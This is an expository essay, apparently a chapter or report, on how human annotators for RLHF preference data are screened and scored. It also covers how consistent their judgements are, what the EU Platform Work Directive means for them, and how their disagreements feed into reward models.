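Buyers on MTurk usually screened workers by approval rating, the share of a worker's past submissions that buyers had accepted. The standard advice was to admit only workers rated 95% or higher. But the rating drops only when work is poor enough for a buyer to reject it. In five studies with 1,875 workers, Matherly (2019) found that buyers rated workers too generously, which made workers hard to tell apart unless they were at the extreme of the scale or held a special status. Matherly advised requiring a rating of 99% instead.

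Suppose, for example, that buyers reject only a tenth of the submissions that deserve rejection. A careful worker who gets 5% of tasks wrong will have a rating of about 99.5%, and a careless one who gets 40% wrong will have about 96%. Both pass a 95% filter. A 99% filter stops most of the careless workers, but after 100 submissions it would also exclude about 9% of the careful ones, who would have two or more rejections, and let through about 9% of the careless ones.

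A strict filter is hardest on newcomers. Someone with one rejection in their first 20 tasks needs 80 approvals in a row to reach a 99% approval rate. Silva notes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that crowdworkers get paid only if the client approves the work. A worker whose task is rejected therefore loses the fee and access to later tasks, which is a reason to avoid ambiguous work.

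Ratings also tend to rise over time. On one online labour market, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from about a third to 85% in six years, and the ratings became less informative about quality. A buyer gains little from being strict, since an honest bad rating mainly helps other buyers. *Boomerang* (2019) describes a system that gives buyers a reason to rate honestly. Workers get early access to new tasks from buyers who rated them highly, so a buyer who overrates a poor worker is likely to get the same person again. Platforms can also change what each level of the scale means. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomised trial of this approach on a labour platform.

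### Tests, attention checks and known answers

A qualification test shows whether someone can do the task when they know the buyer is watching, but not how they will work weeks later. It also excludes people who cannot spare the time, because many vendors do not pay people to take it.

Attention checks catch people who answer without reading. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, describe two common kinds. One asks for participants' favourite sport, but the text above the question tells them to choose "other" and type a particular word. The other adds an impossible statement, such as having had a fatal heart attack while watching television, to a long questionnaire.

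Someone can pass both checks and still skim two long chatbot responses or misunderstand the task. Earlier research cited by Peer and colleagues found that excluding people who fail attention checks is not the same as excluding those who misunderstand the instructions. A pass also does not prove that a person gave the answer, since AI agents can now pass nearly all the conventional checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. The people who fail probably include some who are tired or reading in a second language, as well as those who are not trying.

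Buyers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know, often called a gold set. For preference comparisons, these might be pairs in which one response contains an obvious error. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) recommends that annotators pass a gold set before they start. It describes the common practice as sending out a PDF of instructions and checking quality after the data arrive.

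A gold set measures accuracy on settled questions, not an annotator's judgement of tone or tact. If a buyer includes a contested pair, the "known" answer is only the buyer's opinion, and the buyer ends up screening out annotators who disagree with it. Using the majority's answer does not solve this. Eckman and colleagues give the example of tweets hostile to gay people, which a mostly straight group of annotators may rate as safe.

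### Data quality on different platforms

Peer and colleagues compared five sources of participants in September 2020, asking each for 500 American adults and applying no quality filters. Participants answered attention checks, summarised instructions in their own words, completed standard psychological scales and reported their own results on a number puzzle that tested honesty. Only Prolific provided high-quality data on every measure.

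Prolific's *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* describes a second study, which covered MTurk, Prolific and CloudResearch, a service that recruits from MTurk with its own screening. The study admitted only people with a 95% approval rating and at least 100 past submissions. Even with these requirements, MTurk's data quality was "alarmingly low", while Prolific and CloudResearch did well. Approval ratings did not predict quality, although a 2014 study led by Peer had found that workers with high ratings hardly needed attention checks. The worst data came from MTurk workers who called the site their main source of income but spent few hours a week on it.

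Three of the five authors worked at Prolific. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) gives their result some support. It found that people from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks than people from MTurk, Qualtrics or a student pool.

The largest comparison is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Panels that recruit their own members gave better data than hybrid networks, which in turn did better than marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. The panels charged more but were the cheapest source once the researchers counted only data of adequate quality. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, also works at Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

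None of these studies asked people to compare chatbot responses. Choosing a source for its quality also changes who answers. In the unfiltered study by Peer and colleagues, the mean age was 31.5 on Prolific and 60.4 on Qualtrics. Women made up 53% of the Prolific sample and 34% of the MTurk sample.

### Agreement with the developer

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers also did the flagging and ranking, and looked for about 75% agreement on each. They wanted an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but they treated these figures as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

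This kind of test cannot distinguish skill from opinion. Suppose applicants rank 40 pairs and must match the researchers on at least 30 to pass. Half share the researchers' outlook and match them 80% of the time. The other half are just as careful but have somewhat different values, and match them 70% of the time. About 84% of the first group and 31% of the second would pass, so nearly three in four of the people selected would share the researchers' outlook.

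Screening also makes later agreement rates harder to interpret. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Anthropic did not screen for agreement, and its crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. The tasks and measures differed, but some of the gap may be because OpenAI had turned away people who disagreed.

Anthropic's researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose among the most prolific workers based on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, and banned a few people whose work was very poor. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well.

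*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the two projects to illustrate different roles for annotators. In the "extension" model, annotators apply the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer could handle, so it makes sense to choose people who agree with the developer. In the "evidence" model, which Anthropic's paper follows, annotators provide independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful, so the developer needs people who think well about those questions. On this account, OpenAI's screening was a fault only if the company wanted to learn something its researchers did not already believe.

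Anthropic's method reflected less of the researchers' view of harm but more of their taste in conversation. It probably favoured fluent, well-educated writers, who may judge answers differently from people who write short, plain requests.

Screening annotators can change the result even when it doesn't take their beliefs into account. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful.

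### Agreement with other annotators

In peer review, a second annotator checks the first one's work. This catches random clicking and obvious slips but misses errors that both people are likely to make, such as trusting a confident answer with a false citation. If the platform bases pay, ratings or access on the result, peer review also penalises people whose preferences are unusual.

Suppose 30% of annotators sincerely prefer a response that declines to joke about religion, and 70% prefer one that makes the joke. An annotator in the minority who answers sincerely will match a randomly chosen reviewer 30% of the time, but would match 70% of the time by choosing the joke. If the platform instead compares each answer with the majority of five reviewers, the sincere answer matches 16% of the time, and with fifteen reviewers, 5%. Extra reviewers make the test more reliable on questions of fact,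 but on questions of taste they make it more likely to penalize annotators who sincerely hold the minority view.

If a third of the minority give in, only 20% of the recorded choices favour declining. A sincere vote to decline then matches the majority of five just 6% of the time, so the remaining holdouts face more pressure. The agreement rate between two random annotators rises from 58% to 68%, which makes the data seem better. A reward model trained on the new choices would put the joke 1.4 points ahead instead of 0.8.

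Annotators who do not realise they are in the minority will keep answering sincerely and lose work. Buyers can limit the damage by scoring annotators only on questions with a settled answer and paying the same for any answer to the other questions. Eckman and colleagues advise having several annotators judge each item and treating their disagreement as information.

### Ties, scales and order

The design of the task screen also affects the data, including whether it allows ties. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. Anthropic's scale had no option for a tie, but the company discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

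Suppose 25% of annotators prefer response A, 15% prefer B and 60% see no difference. If annotators have to choose and the undecided pick at random, A wins 55% of comparisons. If they can mark ties and the developer drops those ties, A wins 62.5% of the remaining comparisons, and the data no longer show that most annotators had no preference. With a beta of 0.1, a language model that started out equally likely to write either response would, if trained to the optimum, write A 88% of the time in the first case and more than 99% in the second.

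But undecided people may not pick at random. If 70% of them choose whichever response is on the left, A wins 67% of the time on the left and 43% on the right. Showing each response equally often on both sides brings A's average back to 55%, but a developer who always puts the newer model on the left will overestimate how often people prefer it.

The order of the tasks also affects annotators' judgements. Eckman and colleagues describe how a previous item can shift the next judgement towards it or away from it, and how quality declines as people tire. They recommend a different random order for each annotator.

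A rating scale can record that both responses are bad, which a comparison cannot, but one annotator's 5 may be another's 6. InstructGPT's annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults, and then ranked the responses.

Small changes in layout can alter the labels. In an experiment reported by Eckman and colleagues, annotators marked between 52% and 59% of tweets as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech, depending on which of five labelling designs they used. The accuracy of models trained on these labels varied by two or three percentage points. Showing annotators an AI's suggested answer and asking whether it is correct is faster and cheaper, but it can lead them to accept the AI's mistakes.

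### Written guidelines

Guidelines specify which qualities annotators should favor when two conflict. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases for the final evaluation. An annotator could therefore choose a helpful but slightly inaccurate answer during training and reject it during evaluation, even if their own opinion of it hadn't changed.

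The evaluation guidelines made an exception for a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, annotators had to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The recorded preferences therefore reflect both OpenAI's policy and the annotators' own views.

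Anthropic gave its workers more freedom, so its data reflect their own views more closely but also mix different understandings of "harmless". It told them that "lying isn't helpful", but a written rule has little effect if the task doesn't allow time to follow it. The researchers did not expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses with links that did not work.

Eckman and colleagues draw their advice on guidelines from survey research. They recommend putting definitions on the screen instead of behind a link, making the text readable for a fifteen-year-old, and letting annotators report unclear rules early. Outsiders often cannot check whether developers do this. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public documents on alignment from 2017 onwards and concluded that the company had not disclosed enough about RLHF for outsiders to assess whether its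 systems respect a range of values.

### Training people to fit the formula

Developers can also teach annotators to choose the way the training algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in five studies, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). Participants learned a simple computer game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move loses one point, a coin earns one, reaching the goal earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. They then watched pairs of short clips and chose between them.

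The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip that earns more points. The alternative is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the points lost by not making the best possible moves. If V is the best total available from the starting position, G the points earned in the clip and V′ the best total available from where the clip ends, then

regret = V − (G + V′)

Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so V is 40. In one clip it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, which gives −2 points. It can then earn at most 37 more, so its regret is 5. In the other clip it makes three moves towards the goal, which gives −3 points. It can then earn at most 43 more, so its regret is 0. A person who counts points prefers the first clip and a person who minimises regret prefers the second, so an algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the choice.

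The first study recruited participants from MTurk. Some saw each clip's points and others saw its regret, without being told to use these figures. This was only a proof of concept, since a real developer does not know the true scores. The other studies used Prolific. In the second, participants learned to calculate points or regret and practised with feedback before making 50 choices. In the third, participants received the same training but then switched to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards.

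The fourth study changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The fifth study added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. One group again judged decision-making. Another saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to draw attention to how each clip turned out.

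The table compares each group with its control group. The last column shows whether the scoring rule the algorithm learned from the group's choices led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's did.

| Study | Target | People (target / control) | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned rule improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
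| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, possibly by chance | Yes |
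| New question, with tunnels | How the clip turned out | 10 / 10 | Slightly, possibly by chance | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Unclear | Mixed |

Wording can also have unintended effects. In the fifth study, the question about which path to start with moved choices significantly towards regret, even though regret was not its target. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired participants in the third study.

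These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Outside the first study, the tests compared about 450 to 500 choices per group, but only nine or ten people in each group made those choices. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension survey or ever preferred a clip with the worst possible ending. In the training study, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. In the fourth study, they excluded 33 of 60 people.

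Most language-model training compares single responses, where the choice between these rules makes little difference. The choice matters more for long tasks with many steps, where a sound plan can still turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

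### What annotators can contest

A platform's most severe sanction is to suspend an account, which stops people who cheat but also people the system has wrongly flagged. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had shut them out at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The survey was not specifically about annotators, but it suggests that automated systems can suspend many workers by mistake.

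People with few other options lose the most. Krystal Kauffman began working full time on MTurk in 2015, when a serious illness forced her to work from home. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Kauffman writes that such work was marketed to carers, single parents and people with disabilities. It can also be hard for workers to challenge a platform. Silva cites a 2024 investigation which found that one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

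The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems evaluate their performance and to consult workers' representatives before changing these systems. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can ask for a person to review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

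How these rights apply to ordinary screening is less clear. An annotator who falls below a 99% filter may see fewer tasks and never learn why. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Four countries met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Germany's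 upper house had recently called on the government to produce one (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in passing laws to put these rights into effect. Until those countries act, most annotators in the EU will lack such laws. The directive offers little to annotators in Kenya, Egypt or the United States, because it covers platform work in the EU. A new International Labour Organization treaty on platform work could set minimum standards elsewhere, but only in countries that ratify it.

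## Whether a recorded choice is a stable preference

An annotator can read both responses carefully, follow the guidelines and pass every check without having a settled view about which is better. The recorded choice looks the same whether or not the annotator has one. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply three ideas from that research to RLHF.

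### Three ideas from survey research

People often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, the answers people gave months apart were close to random. Results can also change a lot when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. An annotator who has to choose between two equally good replies to "thank you" is in a similar position to Converse's respondents.

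People can also form a preference while answering. In a 1971 experiment, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. The method of asking changed which features they noticed. Similarly, an annotator might mark a neutral answer about a politician as balanced one day and as evasive the next. Ghafouri and colleagues still accept that if someone would choose response A in 75% of contexts, this is a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on.

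Annotators may also understand the same word differently. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative may choose the response that explains unemployment benefits, while another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive may choose the sympathetic response. Both might make the same choice again next week, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference in interpretation. A developer would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups use the word. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers interpret "helpful" themselves, so some of their disagreements may have been about what the word meant.

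### Asking the same person twice

The most direct test of stability is to show someone the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test. Participants recruited through Prolific compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal details about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. Some of the other 24 choices may have changed to "about the same" instead of reversing.

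If a person chooses A with probability p on each occasion, the probability of making the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

A repeat rate of 68% is equally consistent with people who favour one response in every pair, choosing it 80% of the time, and with people who are certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest.

Judgements can be steadier when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were. When they saw a pair again with the two responses in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. On a preference scale, however, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

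### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. The researchers used a language model to find items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly how much one person's ratings typically shifted in either dataset. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

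The PRISM figure doesn't measure how often people contradicted themselves. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt was identical but the responses differed, and someone can reasonably score two different answers 15 points apart. A stricter search left 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same response from the same model, with an average difference of 35 points.

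The researchers classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes. In one, an annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified another 14 as preferences formed on the spot, including one with scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like carelessness or confusion, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

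These labels are interpretations. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they predictably classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cannot be used to estimate how common such reversals are.

In PluriHarms, the 673 observations came from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words, but an annotator's two ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The annotator may have read the second as an engineering question, so the prompts may not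 be as equivalent as the researcher thought. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but annotators rated it less harmful by more than 15 points 7.9% of the time.

Rewording the instructions seems to have a smaller effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased guidelines reduced agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In its own test with ten freelancers, agreement fell by a similar amount, 0.07.

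### Noise or mixed views

To see how inconsistency affects overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each annotator. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A score of 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across a random set of the same number of ratings from unrelated prompts. Most annotators scored below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators.

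The researchers then split the annotators at the median for consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points. This is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's summary describes it as the shift that filtering causes. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

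They also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half reversed the majority on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The paper reports that filtering reversed 18.6% of majorities, but does not say how many prompts this percentage is based on. If there were 150, for example, the 17 reversals would be 11%, and only both sets of reversals together would reach about 19%.

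A larger problem is that the score does not measure whether people would repeat their answers. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-injury 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100, and another rates them 10, 20, 50, 80 and 95. The variances are 32.5 and 1,355. If random sets of each person's ratings have an average variance of 1,000, the first annotator scores 0.03 and the second 1.36. The filter would remove the second annotator, who might give the same ratings next week. Those ratings may vary simply because the annotator distinguishes between a person asking how to stay safe and one asking for instructions. Removing this annotator would also make the average harsher, because their mean rating is 51 and the first annotator's is 92.

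In their test of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues expected annotators to rate a question about self-injury as less harmful if it stated a protective purpose, yet making that distinction raises an annotator's inconsistency score. Filtering out annotators with high scores therefore probably removes some noise and some people with finely graded views, in unknown proportions. Demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, so the filter did not obviously exclude one group more than others. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

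They also respond to several objections. One is that the inconsistent annotators were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistency varies with content and persists among people who pass attention checks, though these checks can miss skimming. Another is that better statistical models of noise could solve the problem. They reply that a single noise model treats answers given without an opinion the same as answers that depend on context, while a developer should discard the first kind but may want to keep the second. A third is that testing costs too much. They reply that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference data or how much they affect finished models.

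Repeating items would also address the weakness in their filter, because a developer could then remove people whose second answers are unrelated to their first and keep those with mixed but steady views.

### Choices swapped in secret

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Fifty Prolific participants each judged 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

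Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 did not object to any. The reported margin of error, 86% to 94%, treats the swaps as independent even though each person saw four, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Earlier experiments found similar behaviour when researchers swapped photographs of faces that people had chosen between.

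Wu used language models to sort the written reasons, then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the response was not the one they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fitted their original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a reason too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

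The result is good evidence against relying on annotators to catch recording errors. Their explanations may also be unreliable, since in about a fifth of the swaps people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A developer who checks the quality of choices by asking annotators to explain them may get plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the choice.

The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because ordinary platforms don't swap the choices and the stored label is the one the annotator clicked. Someone who failed to notice a swap may still have preferred one response for good reasons, then forgotten its wording or trusted the page over their own memory. The reasons people gave fitted the original choice more often than the swapped response, which suggests that many remembered something of what they had liked. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the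 manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu argues that preferences form during the task, and cites studies in which a swapped choice influenced what people chose later. But this experiment did not ask participants to judge the same pairs again, which would have shown whether their choices were stable. It also required participants to write reasons and hid the other response, whereas annotators often see both responses throughout and only click.

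### What agreement near 70% can mean

Developers more often report an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same response. This measures whether different people agree, not whether one person would make the same choice again.

| Project | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries, 2020 | Annotators and researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
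| WebGPT, 2021 | Contractors and researchers | 74% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Contractors with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened annotators with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | A separate, unscreened group with each other | 77% |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Crowdworkers and researchers | About 63% |

Bai and colleagues called Anthropic's 63% agreement rate "poor". It came from about 320 comparisons, and they suspected these were harder than usual because their reward model also did worse on them. Wu's participants matched the labels in the same company's data only 56% of the time. Careless crowdworkers cannot fully explain rates like these, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of summaries.

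Very different situations can produce an agreement rate of 73%.

| How people choose | Two people agree | One person repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|
| On every pair, everyone has an 84% chance of choosing the better response | 73% | 73% |
| Everyone is certain, and agrees, on 46% of pairs and picks at random on the rest | 73% | 73% |
| Everyone has a fixed view, and each pair divides people 84% to 16% | 73% | 100% |

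If people have fixed views, a developer can learn from their disagreement that a minority holds preferences the reward model won't reflect. If they pick at random on half the pairs, those pairs contain no preference to learn. Asking the same people again would show whether their views are fixed, and asking many people about each pair would show whether they lean one way in general or are certain about some pairs and guess on others.

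The agreement rate also depends on how the developer counts ties. Suppose two annotators choose the same response on 60% of pairs and opposite responses on 10%, and one of them marks a tie on the other 30%. Their agreement is 60% if only exact matches count, 75% if a tie against a choice counts as half a match, as it did for WebGPT, and 86% if the developer drops the pairs with a tie.

Ties account for much of the disagreement in some recent studies. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator marked a tie while the other picked a side. When both picked a side, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.68, or about 84% raw agreement if each side wins equally often. People who compared research proposals for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time and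 directly opposite answers 10% of the time. Agreement is higher when the comparisons are easier or the annotators more alike. In *TaP* (2025), it was close to 80%, even though annotators could mark ties.

### When averaging helps

Developers can reply, often correctly, that many comparisons have a clearly better answer and that random mistakes cancel out over a large dataset. If each person has an 80% chance of choosing the better response and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five people will choose it 94% of the time. A reward model can similarly average out mistakes with one judgement per pair, because it learns from many comparable pairs.

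Random clicking weakens a preference without reversing it. Suppose 90% of annotators would choose A over B if they all paid attention, but 30% of them click at random. A then wins 78% of comparisons, and its lead in the reward model's scores falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Random mistakes can still make a reward model favour length over accuracy, as in the earlier example of hasty annotators.

Some evidence suggests that averaging works in practice. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared them. Reliability was above 0.96, where 1 means that the halves match perfectly. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if training had averaged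 out some of the crowdworkers' random mistakes.

Averaging does not remove mistakes that are biased in the same direction, and two random halves of a dataset will share that bias. In PluriHarms, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart on a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, but the individual differences almost cancelled, with average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so a gap of about 15 points remained.

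Annotators without an opinion can reverse the majority among those who have one. Suppose half the annotators have a view and 60% of them prefer the shorter response, while the other half have no view and choose the longer one 70% of the time. The shorter response then wins 45% of comparisons, and adding more annotators in the same proportions doesn't change that.

A shared leaning of this kind may explain a weakness in Anthropic's reward model. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model chose the better response 86% of the time. In its three most confident errors, it chose a thorough but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. Another possible reason, suggested by Bai and colleagues, is that people wrote the test answers, while the reward model had learned only from text written by models.

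Clear differences between responses also become rarer as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted choices less accurately when both responses scored highly. Human evaluators in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) struggled to stay consistent on complex, high-quality responses, and sometimes preferred A to B and B to C but C to A. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce that pattern. Developers can still collect clear preferences between strong models' responses if they select pairs that differ in a way people care about, but two polished answers to the same everyday request often give annotators little reason to prefer one.

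## From many annotators to one model

Even careful annotators with stable views disagree, and a reward model has to combine their conflicting judgments into a single score for each response. How much this matters depends on how widely the annotators' views differ and which views the averaged score reflects.

### How far background shifts a label

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens tested whether people of different backgrounds label the same text differently. They recruited 1,484 Americans through Prolific, in samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 annotations in a dataset called POPQUORN. Of the participants, 262 rated how offensive Reddit comments were and 506 rated how polite work emails were, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 459 answered reading questions by highlighting part of a passage, and the rest rewrote emails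 to sound more polite.

The table gives the average differences between people who judged the same item, with other traits held constant. The reading score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the highlighted words matched the correct answer. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian participants | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
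| White and Asian participants | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Hispanic and Asian participants | −0.41 | +0.06* | −0.15 |
| Women and men | −0.02* | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Ages 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00* |
| Graduate degree and high school | +0.05* | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Most of these gaps are a few tenths of a point or less. For comparison, the emails that participants had rewritten averaged 3.6 for politeness and the originals averaged 2.8, so an email's wording affected its score far more than who read it.

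Some of the gaps are also less certain than the significance tests suggest. Each person rated about 50 comments or emails, but the statistical model treated those ratings as coming from 50 different people. If lasting differences between people accounted for a tenth of the variation, the margins of error should be about 2.4 times as wide. The gap between Black and Asian participants' ratings of offensiveness would then no longer be significant, though the gap in politeness ratings still would be.

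Pei and Jurgens also compared their offensiveness ratings with the scores that earlier annotators had given the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants, and they suggest that the earlier annotators were probably White. The number of ratings per comment could explain much of this difference. Each comment received 8.7 ratings on average, which in a representative sample means about six from White participants and one from a Black participant. One rating is much noisier than an average of six. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.29, the level of agreement the study reports, using one rating instead of six would lower the correlation from 0.66 to about 0.42 even if both groups held identical views.

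Other studies have found that background explains little. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed judgements of whether 6,920 English and Spanish tweets were sexist. Six people labelled each tweet, and the statistical model allowed for consistent differences between annotators. According to the abstract, demographic traits explain 8% of the variation, but the figure in the results section includes leftover error, so the true share is smaller. The content of the tweet accounted for most of the rest.

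### Why groups predict individuals poorly

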